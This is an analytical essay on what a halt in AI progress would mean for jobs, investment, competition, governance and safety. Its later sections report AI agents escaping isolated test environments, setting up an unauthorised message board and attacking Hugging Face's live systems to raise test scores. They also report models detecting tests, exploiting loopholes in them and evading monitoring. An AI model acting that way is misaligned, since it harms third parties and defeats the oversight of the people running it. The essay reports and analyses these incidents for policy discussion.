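Programming is the best place to look for weak links, because AI has changed it more than almost any other work. Suppose writing code is 40% of the work of producing software, the elasticity is 0.5, and design, testing and other work stay the same. If AI tripled the amount of code, output of finished software would rise by only 36%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 67%.

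The people who test and review the code would then hold back output. If testing and review made up another 30% of the work and AI tripled the speed of those tasks too, output would rise by 88%, even if AI got no faster at writing code.

The industry's history fits this pattern. Jones and Tonetti estimate that since 1987 software firms have automated about 3.2% of their remaining human tasks each year, almost twice the rate for American business since 1950. Yet productivity in software grew by only 1.8% a year, compared with 1.2% for business as a whole. Their estimates imply no net gain from anything besides automation, such as people getting better at the tasks they still did.

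This is weak evidence for the theory, because the estimate assumes an elasticity of 0.3 and again relies on ChatGPT's account of which tasks firms had automated. Nearly all of the period it covers was also before AI could write much code.

### Could faster science get around the weak links?

AI that could never do most jobs might still raise growth by helping scientists invent things that make those jobs more productive. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins and can do almost nothing else, but a drug developed with its help could let a nurse care for more patients. Jones stresses that an idea, unlike a machine, can be used by everyone at once. A narrow AI that produced many good ideas could therefore improve work it can't do.

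This is the strongest reason to think that the simple formula, which assumes that the remaining tasks do not improve, underestimates the effect of strong tools. But research has weak links too. The Gradient describes a scientist whose work consists of summarising papers and moving liquids between test tubes. If AI does only the summarising, the scientist still has to do the laboratory work before there is anything new to summarise. Aghion, Jones and Jones argued in 2019 that such bottlenecks can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates much of the search for ideas.

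Ideas also get harder to find. In the Anthropic Institute's model, research effort has to grow by 4.8% a year to keep income per person growing at 1.67%. Doubling research effort once would at first double the pace of new ideas, but this boost would fade over several decades, leaving the total contribution of ideas to productivity about 27% higher. To keep incomes growing at 5% a year through ideas alone, research effort would have to grow by about 14% a year. AI could supply that growth as long as it kept taking over more of the research process. If it stopped at reading, calculation and planning, growth in research effort would eventually fall back to the rate at which people could run more experiments.

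Faster science adds little to economic growth by 2030. Even in the extreme case, Korinek and colleagues find that the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI. They call this a lower bound, partly because their model doesn't let new ideas lead to further automation. Over 20 or 30 years, faster science could easily matter more than the direct savings from automating office work.

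Some of the benefit would not appear in GDP, which mainly records what people buy and sell. Conversable Economist suggests that research with AI might give people now alive several more decades of good health. Most people would value that far more than a few extra percentage points of growth.

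## Who gains, and what happens to the investment, if progress stops

If AI stopped improving, some people would gain much more than others from existing models. Investors would have a more urgent problem, because they are spending so much on data centres that the investment makes sense only if AI soon earns far more than it does now.

### Income goes to whatever stays scarce

Competition pushes the price of anything plentiful down towards what it costs to produce. The gains from cheap AI therefore tend to go to people who own or can do something that AI doesn't make plentiful.

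Take the weak-link economy of 100 equally important tasks, and suppose again that AI makes 50 of them free. Each worker in the other 50 then earns four times as much as before. If the displaced workers can move into those tasks, they earn four times as much too. If they can't, they earn nothing, even though total output has doubled. (The model leaves out land and equipment, which would take a share of the income and lower pay in crowded occupations.)

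Many workers will find it hard to change occupations. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), estimates that about 11 million US workers in shrinking occupations may need new jobs over the next decade. The estimate ranges from 6 to 16 million, depending partly on how fast firms automate. Office support, retail and transport are shrinking, while health care, construction and management are growing. Only about one worker in seven could switch with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential. Most of the shrinking jobs are also badly paid, so the workers who most need to move have little money for retraining.

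How much the owners of AI gain depends on competition. A sole supplier could charge just under what the displaced workers used to cost and keep nearly all of the saving. If several suppliers were equally good, most of the saving would go to customers.

Chips and places to run them are scarce for now, and their owners have gained a great deal. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT came out. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. AI firms' demand has also raised the price of memory chips, and makers of consumer electronics are passing the increase on to their customers, according to Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog.

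Construction workers have gained too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, compares 319,000 new construction jobs at data centres with 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI. But these jobs end when construction does. Furman also reports that spending on non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell by 13% in a year, so some of the workers may have moved from building factories and offices to building data centres.

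### Wide use, little profit

Census Bureau figures in the same Goldman Sachs research show that a quarter of American firms use AI, rising to more than 60% in computing and publishing. Another 28.2% plan to use it within six months, according to CFi.CN's *高盛AI报告* (2026). Larger firms are more likely to use AI. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* describes an earlier Census study, from last winter, in which 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when the researchers weighted firms by number of employees.

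Other sources give much higher numbers than the Census because they measure different things, as Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026*. The payments company Ramp found that 55.9% of the businesses in its data paid for an AI product in September. In McKinsey's survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI for something, but 36% of them worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. The Census figure is the best guide to the typical firm.

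McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 80% of respondents thought AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. The share who credited AI with at least 5% of profit and called its effect significant stayed at about 6%. This fits the AI100 panel's view that AI is "not yet paying its way".

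Profits can stay flat even if the gains are real, because when every firm in an industry saves the same amount, competition passes the saving on to customers. AI suppliers also take a share in fees, and about a fifth of respondents said that running costs had limited their use of AI. Some software companies are probably losing income, since 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying a product because they could build it with AI.

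But lower prices would still show up in national productivity, which measures output after adjusting for prices. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that AI's effect on productivity appears small so far and that the recent pickup mostly has older causes. So the total gain is probably still small, regardless of who receives it.

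If models stopped improving, lagging firms would have time to catch up with the leaders, and the technology alone would give no firm much advantage. The consulting firm BCG argues that when all companies have the same powerful but uneven AI, the ones that combine it best with their staff will win. BCG sells advice on doing this, but the argument is sound. It also implies that experienced staff who know where the models fail would be worth more.

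### The missing white-collar jobs

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a recent estimate of harm to workers by the Burning Glass Institute and another research group, RAISE US. They estimate that the United States, which has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, would have 33.4 million if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the gap of 1.5 million comes from hiring that never happened rather than from layoffs.

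The researchers mention AI, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. The last two are more likely explanations for the early part of the fall, because very few firms had AI doing office work in the spring of 2023. The trend line is also doubtful, since it assumes that the supply of workers keeps growing as it did before 2020. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026), in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, said that growth in both jobs and the labour force had been near zero over the past year.

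Job advertisements are better evidence because they allow a comparison between industries. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while across the broader economy it hardly changed. But the average includes the boom of 2021 and 2022, and if software companies hired unusually many beginners then, the entry-level share would have dropped afterwards even without AI.

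Layoff figures are less informative. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that companies attributed about 1,200 layoffs to AI in October, compared with an average of roughly 5,000 a month since May 2023. Goldman sees the most pressure in marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology. Carollo and colleagues also find some effect on people early in their careers and on a few narrow occupations. AI has probably caused part of the 1.5 million shortfall, but nobody has shown that it caused most of it.

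A plateau would not quickly bring these jobs back, because most firms have yet to adopt existing models. Employers' forecasts are a poor guide to how many more will be lost. In McKinsey's survey, 39% of respondents expect AI to reduce their organisation's workforce in the coming year, but the share who expected a reduction last year was about double the share who now report one.

### Gains across borders

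Furman estimates that about three-quarters of the extra American spending on data centres goes on imports, so much of the immediate gain goes to countries that make the equipment. The investment firm PIMCO singles out the Korean and Taiwanese stock markets as winners. These countries would also lose most if the orders stopped.

Countries that use AI but don't build it earn little from the boom, but a halt would let them buy the best AI more cheaply. Those that sell office services abroad, such as call centres, could still lose export income to existing models.

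Access matters as well as price. BCG notes that in June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its strongest models, and later reversed the order. No government can withdraw an open-weight model like this, because anyone may download its weights and run it on their own machines. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, which gives other countries an alternative to American suppliers.

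### Would the leading AI companies keep their profits?

Open-weight models are close behind the best closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best open model on a given date. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. On Epoch AI's own index, the lag has averaged four months since January. The true gap may be larger, because developers can tune models to public tests. *How far behind are open models?* estimates a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

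Open models that improve at the same speed as the best closed models never catch up with them. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, calls this "perpetual catch-up". The best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, and the price of a task drops sharply once an open model can do it. If the closed models stopped improving, open models that kept their pace would match them in three to ten months. Anyone with chips could then sell the same ability, and the price would fall towards the cost of running the model.

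Something like this happened on a small scale when OpenAI's pretraining stalled. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, the open model DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release. The gap between open models and the leading labs' models on private and public benchmarks was smallest around January 2025. Reasoning models then gave the leading labs a new product to sell.

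Catching up could take longer if progress stopped because it became too expensive, since a follower with a smaller budget might stop at a lower level than the leaders. The leading companies also have unreleased models, which give them a further advantage that these comparisons don't include.

The leaders might keep most of their customers even if rivals' models were just as good. Carollo and colleagues cite data showing that fewer than 6% of consumers who use AI, and fewer than 6% of businesses in Ramp's sample, use open models or the platforms associated with them. Habit, trust and links to a company's other software make people slow to switch. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with many users also have an advantage because they can train models directly on those users' feedback. That would matter most for work that a computer can't check.

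But the small market share of open models today is weaker support for this view than it looks. Many customers pay for a closed model because it is better, and a halt would remove that reason. Carollo and colleagues also report large recent gains for open models on services that let programmers switch easily between suppliers. Competition is already putting pressure on prices. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) gives the model's price as $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half that of Claude Opus 5.5.

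A halt would also save the leading companies money, because they could stop racing to build the next model. Suppose a company earns $100 from customers and spends $40 on running its models and $80 on research and training, losing $20. If research and training no longer produced much and the company cut that spending to $10, it could halve its prices without losing money, even if it attracted no new customers. It would struggle to make the cut quickly if it had signed contracts for several more years of computing power.

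Most likely, programmers and firms that buy AI for repetitive work would switch to the cheapest option, while consumers and cautious organisations would mostly stay with the company they knew. The leading companies could survive and even become profitable, but they would be worth much less than investors now hope.

### From a plateau to a fall in the markets

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and will probably spend roughly twice that in 2026. It argues that these firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow to match. If progress stopped, orders for chips and sites meant for training larger models would fall first. Data centres that serve existing models would keep their customers, at least for a while.

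Chips would then lose value quickly. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) breaks down the cost of a typical 200-megawatt data center campus into about $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for power connections, and $5.6 billion for chips and other computing equipment. If the equipment lasts five years and everything else lasts twenty, the owner has to earn about $1.25 billion a year to recover these costs, before paying for electricity or interest.

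A working chip loses value as better ones come out. If performance per dollar keeps growing at its recent rate of 49% a year, new chips will do 3.3 times as much work for the same money as chips that are three years old. The rent an old chip can earn over those three years falls by about 70% even if demand holds up, and by more if cancelled training runs leave chips idle. Old chips would keep more of their value if AI levelled off because chips had stopped improving.

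Debt determines who takes the loss. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outside investors will supply more than half of the $2.9 trillion needed between 2025 and 2028. Borrowing often covers 70–80% of the cost of buildings and power equipment, so a 20–30% fall in their value would wipe out the owners' stake.

Meta went further with its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. It sold 80% of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl, and the joint venture borrowed $27 billion towards a cost of about $30 billion. From 2029, Meta will rent the site for four years at a time and can leave whenever a lease ends. If it does, the owners sell the part it leaves, and Meta must make up the shortfall if the sale price is below a guaranteed minimum. The lenders are therefore safe as long as Meta can pay, but Meta does not record the future rent or the guarantee as debts in its accounts.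 Large technology companies together have about $970 billion in lease commitments, of which $660 billion is off their balance sheets.

AI developers rent from cloud companies, which rent from property owners, who borrow from private lenders, so weak demand for AI could hurt all of them at once. Outsiders could find it hard to tell which of them were in trouble. Van Nieuwerburgh says it would be premature to call this a risk to the whole financial system.

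Share prices depend on what people expect, so they could fall before any of these payments came due. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that owning shares in AI can partly insure workers against losing their jobs to it. That insurance would fail in a plateau, because the shares would fall while existing models went on replacing workers. Some households might lose money on their shares as well as their jobs.

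### How much damage a correction would do

Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what the boom has added to the American economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment. This investment alone had raised GDP by about 0.3%. Rising AI share prices made people richer and encouraged them to spend, which brought the total to about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

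The model also works roughly in reverse. If the building stopped and the share gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which would slow the economy without causing a recession.

If progress stopped and AI companies borrowed less, builders of homes and factories could borrow more cheaply. The boom has pushed up interest rates, and Lael Brainard (2025) argues in *Artificial intelligence structural shifts and monetary policy* that AI's demand for capital has crowded out investment in other industries.

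Still, this estimate is probably too mild. Furman, in *What If?*, warns that the Fed's model handles the financial system poorly and tends to show small responses, partly because economists estimated it from calm periods. The model can't represent a lender that fails because it misjudged what a data centre was worth, and such failures turn a fall in share prices into a crisis. The estimate also covers only the United States, where lower imports would offset part of the loss. Taiwan and South Korea would lose export orders directly.

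A downturn could also speed up the automation that existing AI allows. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman's finding that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until recessions. If they did so again, a halt in AI progress that caused a recession could eliminate more jobs in its first year or two than steady progress would have.

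### Railways, fibre and chips

Investors have lost money on useful infrastructure before. The table gives Van Nieuwerburgh's comparison of American building booms.

| Boom | Period | Average yearly investment, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
| AI (projected in March 2026) | 2025–2032 | 2.8% |

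Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports that a later version of the work raised the AI figure to 3.63%, or $10.3 trillion in all. These projections assume that building continues, so a plateau would make them too high.

The newsletter essay *Financed Like Utilities* notes that the panics of 1873 and 1893 bankrupted hundreds of railways, and that the telecoms bust destroyed about $2 trillion when only a few per cent of the new fibre was in use. But the tracks and cables remained, new owners bought them cheaply, and passengers and internet users benefited for decades. However, Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) points out that the government took on much of the railways' risk while the owners kept the rewards, until Congress stepped in.

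AI's investors are better placed in some ways. As the newsletter Waggs Token Rate Observer argues, sales already show demand for AI, much of the money comes from very profitable companies, and a chip, unlike a railway, can move to another customer or country. Shareholders would also take losses before lenders.

Users would be left with less, though, because idle chips become obsolete, whereas fibre that nobody needed in 2001 was still good ten years later. An owner who bought no new equipment for the $8.2 billion campus would have about $2 billion worth of building and power connections left after five years, if the building could be used for something else.

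The trained models are more like the old tracks and cables. They don't wear out, and anyone can copy an open-weight model at almost no cost, so users would still have it if the company that trained it failed. For a few years they could run these models very cheaply on surplus chips. Once those chips were out of date, the price of using AI would have to rise enough to pay for new ones.

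## A world of strong tools without general intelligence

A strong tool is an AI system that is very capable at some kinds of work but cannot, or is not allowed to, do the rest. Several researchers have described in detail how people might live with such tools for a decade or more. Their accounts differ mainly over what would keep AI from taking over human thinking altogether: the way companies build AI, the slowness of institutions, a political decision or a failure of the technology.

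### What holds AI back in each account

The oldest of these accounts is *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) by Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology. Drexler argued that AI could become very capable without being a single machine with its own aims. Companies develop AI to perform tasks, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and each task has a deadline and a limited scope and budget. AI research is also a set of such tasks, so companies can automate it piece by piece. Eventually they would have services that develop new services on request. Drexler called the result Comprehensive AI Services, because the collection could do whatever people wanted even if no single system could do it all.

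Capabilities don't plateau in Drexler's world, and the services could become far better than people at everything. But that world has no general agent, meaning a system that pursues its own aims across many areas for a long time. Developments since 2019 partly support his view. Companies sell AI by the task, and a model usually starts each job with no memory of the last one. However, the leading companies have each put most skills into one general model instead of spreading them over many specialised ones.

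Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect AI to keep improving. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it with electricity, which took about 40 years to transform factories because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. They expect AI to take decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. In the meantime, more and more jobs would consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results.

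In a 2035 scenario from the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit, people build powerful AI tools for fields such as science and medicine but choose not to build general systems that act on their own. The scenario depends on companies and governments keeping to that choice even though a rival could gain by breaking it, so it is more useful as a goal than as a forecast.

The OECD paper by Hobbs and colleagues sets out four paths to 2030 without giving them probabilities. Only one of them, "progress stalls", is a plateau.

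| Account | Does AI keep improving? | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive AI Services | Yes, past human level | Each system does a limited task |
| AI as Normal Technology | Yes | Slow adoption and human control |
| Tool-AI scenario for 2035 | Yes, in chosen fields | A decision not to build general, autonomous systems |
| Progress stalls | Hardly at all | Technical limits, lack of investment, or policy |
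| Progress slows | Yes, but more slowly | Weak learning on the job; robots confined mostly to controlled settings |
| Progress continues | Yes, rapidly | Weak learning on the job and in complex real-world settings |
| Progress accelerates | Yes, dramatically | Physical work, where robots still mostly lag behind people |

### How far 2026 has passed the stalled case

For the stalled path, Hobbs and colleagues assumed that the length of task models could complete in late 2025 would double once and then stop growing. The best systems in mid-2030 would then succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person four hours, mathematics problems that take three hours, and general computer tasks that take three minutes.

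The software figure was out of date within months. Anthropic reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, four times that figure. METR later estimated about a working week for GPT-6 Astra, ten times the original figure. That is close to the two days that Hobbs and colleagues give for 2030 if progress slows, assuming they mean 48 hours of work. In mathematics, AI on the stalled path can solve some university-level problems in 2030 but struggles with new ones, whereas AI systems proved major new theorems in 2026.

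Other parts of the stalled path still describe the best models fairly well. In it, models' memories amount to notes and snapshots, and robots handle only simple tasks unless engineers train them extensively for a particular setting. In one variant, "AI as a narrow tool", AI improves at programming and mathematics, but the improvement doesn't spread to other work. This variant is closer to the AI of 2026, except that its systems cannot pursue a larger goal over a long period, while today's models can if a computer can check their progress.

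In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues thought it plausible that progress would slow or level off before 2030. That could still happen, but AI would now plateau with much stronger and more uneven abilities than the OECD imagined.

### Pressure to turn tools into agents

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a world of passive tools would not last. He was answering proposals to build AI that gives advice and leaves every action to people.

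Part of his argument is economic. Suppose a job has 100 steps, and an AI system needs one minute for each. Working alone, it finishes in an hour and 40 minutes. If a person spends five minutes approving each step, the job takes ten hours, more than eight of them spent on approvals. A company that drops the approvals can undercut one that keeps them.

The other part is that a system learns and reasons better if it can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think. These choices are actions, so even a system that only answers questions will answer them better if its developers train it to act.

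On Drexler's account, however, a system can make such choices within a task without having any aims beyond it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that companies have commercial reasons to keep control of their products. For example, the self-driving car company Waymo was careful and grew, while its competitor Cruise lost its permits after an accident and closed its robotaxi business. Governments can also require a person to approve certain decisions, as they do for prescriptions, although people who approve hundreds of decisions a day may stop reading them.

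Gwern has been right about the market so far, since AI companies now compete to sell agents. An incident in July 2026 also weakened the idea that limiting a system's task limits its actions. During OpenAI's internal tests of cybersecurity skills, AI agents escaped their isolated environments and attacked the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as an autonomous effort to score higher on the test. The task was narrow and finite, but the agents' methods went far beyond what anyone had intended.

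An AI agent without general intelligence can write software for days unsupervised and still be unable to run a small shop. If Gwern's argument is right, the strong tools available during a plateau would probably be agents, which would make them more useful and harder to supervise than the word "tool" implies.

### Limits that people choose

During 2026 the leading companies began to discuss choosing to limit AI progress. Unlike a natural limit, which applies to everyone, a chosen limit applies only to those who accept it or whom a government can compel, and the people who chose it can lift it at any time.

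The Hugging Face attack and other incidents prompted an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the American government to help build a way of slowing AI development if necessary. Axios says the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them might be better off if everyone slowed down, but each gains by racing ahead while the others wait.

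In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He was not calling for a plateau, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

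The second essay announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better protect its model weights and to improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff off improving its models and onto work such as alignment.

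*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that six weeks is very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is modest compared with the pace of progress, though. METR found that the time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, and at that rate it grows by about 30% in six weeks.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but doubts that AI companies should be allowed to regulate themselves, especially since Anthropic was ahead and preparing to go public. Because a leading company keeps its lead when it slows everyone down, there is good reason to have somebody else set the limit, but this doesn't show that the limit is a bad idea.

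#### A limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki suggested that all developers could agree not to train models beyond a certain point, measured by pretraining loss and other figures, until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is developing a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. A limit on loss per token would therefore stop Anthropic first. Measuring loss per character instead would easily correct this.

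Cheating is harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it gives zero probability to some text that does occur. A developer could cheat more subtly by making a model assign a probability of 10^−30 to one token in every thousand, which would raise its average loss by about 0.07. A model with a true score of 0.69, in the range where Pachocki expects transformative new abilities, would then appear to score 0.76, like OpenAI's best model in his figures. Auditors would have to inspect the training program and data to catch this.

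Kaplan's more basic objection was that a limit on loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) gives the example of GPT-4.5, which has a lower loss than o3 (about 0.876 against 0.90) but scores only 137 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, compared with 149 for o3. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

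Kaplan also fears that companies would respond by shifting effort to reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to teach models unintended behaviour. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved for almost three years, so the company has in effect already tested a limit on loss by accident. Its models still improved greatly during that time. A formal limit would probably also change the kind of progress more than stop it. Larsen and colleagues think current base models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. They still support the proposed limit, because an incomplete limit could be extended later.

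Limits on training compute have a similar weakness. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that most planned laws were based on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the route to more capable AI. Faisal reports that Anthropic disclosed that it trained most Claude models released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, so a rule starting at that level would not have covered them.

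Other proposals are broader. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would restrict all the compute that a company spends on making AI more capable, including experiments. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project prefers a ceiling on risk itself, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, enforced by outside assessors. That is closest to what people care about, but nobody can yet measure such a risk with nearly enough precision. Kaplan's proposal seems more practical. It would track the abilities of finished models, their skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

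### Ten years with the models of December 2026

Suppose nobody ever trains a model more capable than the best ones on sale in December 2026. Chips still keep improving, engineers can build any software around the models, and companies can find cheaper ways to provide the same abilities. What would the world look like in December 2036?

Using AI would cost far less than it does now. If performance per dollar kept growing by 49% a year, a dollar would buy 54 times as much computation after ten years. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside guess that OpenAI spent nearly $1 million on computing for its Navier–Stokes proof. The same computation would cost about $19,000 in 2036, which a university department could afford for an ordinary research question.

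Systems built on the models would also keep improving for a while, even if the models did not. Astra did far better at unfamiliar games once the software around it preserved its reasoning, so programmers have probably not yet found everything that existing models can do. Better records of past mistakes would help with office work. Nobody knows how far this could go. If good enough notes could substitute for learning on the job, AI could still become much more general without better models.

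Breast screening shows what hospitals could gain from AI even if it stopped improving. In The Lancet in January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the final results of a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists working with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that using AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

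The trial began in 2021, so newer software was available long before the final results came out. Doctors must now choose between a system with good evidence behind it and a newer one that may be better. If models were frozen, they would not face this choice, and ten years is enough time to approve a system, install it and train staff in most rich countries. But AI would still not perform the biopsies or the operations, and a country with too few surgeons would find more cancers than it could treat promptly.

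Software could become much more reliable. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, for example that it never reads memory it shouldn't. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, a small operating system kernel. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Over ten years, as prices fall, programmers could extend such proofs to much of the code that banks, hospitals and power companies depend on. People would then spend more time deciding what the software should do, because a proof covers only the properties somebody has written down.

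Drug research would change more slowly. Suppose that finding a promising molecule and testing it in the laboratory takes four years, and that clinical trials and approval take another eight. If AI cut the first part to one year, the total would fall from 12 years to nine, and a project started in 2027 would still not reach patients until 2036. Choosing better molecules matters more than speed. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail, and if AI helped researchers reduce that to eight in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines.

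Gusev and Bernal Neira's AI agents faced a similar barrier in the one field that needed a laboratory, where they could only propose experiments. Automated laboratories could ease this constraint during the decade, since robots can perform many routine procedures without general intelligence.

Gusev and Bernal Neira also observe that institutions take years to change while models change within months, so a curriculum or safeguard designed for today's models is out of date by the time it takes effect. In the frozen world, a school could introduce a course in 2029 that still suited the tools of 2034. Insurers would have years of data on how often a system made expensive mistakes, and could price cover for them. Journals could work out which results needed human review. This is badly needed, because checking already takes up some of the time that AI saves. In a survey of 637 scientists that Gusev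 and Bernal Neira cite, 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

By 2036 this world would probably resemble the one Narayanan and Kapoor describe, though with more autonomous tools. Most offices would use AI for most routine work. People would still run long projects with unclear goals, deal with clients, do most physical work outside controlled settings, and take the blame when something went wrong.

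### What a plateau would do for safety

The most obvious benefit of a plateau is more time to gather evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in useless rules, while those that wait for evidence may leave people unprotected. The dilemma is severe now because models change faster than evidence about them accumulates. If models stopped changing, researchers could study the same ones for years.

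A plateau would particularly help with testing. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could be missed. Researchers who now have a few weeks with a model before its release could spend years learning how it represents its situation and why it behaves differently under observation. Mistakes would also be less dangerous, because a system of fixed ability is much less likely to outgrow its safeguards.

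AI without general intelligence may still be unsafe, even if harm is less likely. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board that OpenAI's agents set up in July, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said that the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". The models frozen in December would be more capable than the ones those agents ran on.

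Regulators would have time to turn company promises into law. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues note that most such measures are voluntary. However, a long plateau could make voters and politicians lose interest. Funding for safety research might shrink as the investment boom ends, leaving the extra years largely unused.

#### Misuse of existing models

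If AI progress stopped, criminals and hostile states could still use the capabilities that already exist. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two of OpenAI's newest models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards and nobody was defending the network, so a real attack would be harder. But cyberattacks could still become cheaper and more common without any further improvement in the models.

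Safeguards at the leading companies would also matter less over time. The best open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly three to ten months, and users can remove the safeguards from a model they run themselves. If open models caught up once closed ones stopped improving, anyone could have these abilities without restrictions by late 2027.

Defenders would have an important advantage in the frozen world because attackers would stop getting new models. A software company could use the same AI to find and fix the weaknesses an attacker would find, and expect the repairs to last. When models keep improving, each new one may find weaknesses that the last one missed. After a dangerous first few years, well-maintained systems would probably be safer than they are today. Old equipment that nobody updates, such as the controllers in many factories and water plants, would be in more danger.

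People cannot patch their immune systems the way they patch software. Several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Vaccines, better ventilation and controls on the sale of dangerous materials can reduce this risk, but they take years to put in place. Narayanan and Kapoor favour defences outside the model, like these, against misuse in general, because a request often doesn't reveal the user's intent. For example, a request for a polite email to a company's accountant could come from a colleague or a fraudster.

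#### Surveillance and power

Surveillance needs very little progress in AI, because cheap models already read messages and recognise faces well. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people to watch a population of 16 million. If each person in a population of that size produced 10,000 tokens of messages and speech a day, and a small model read a million tokens for ten cents, reading everything would cost $16,000 a day. Collecting the data would be harder and more expensive than reading it, so laws about who may collect and keep personal data would be an important protection.

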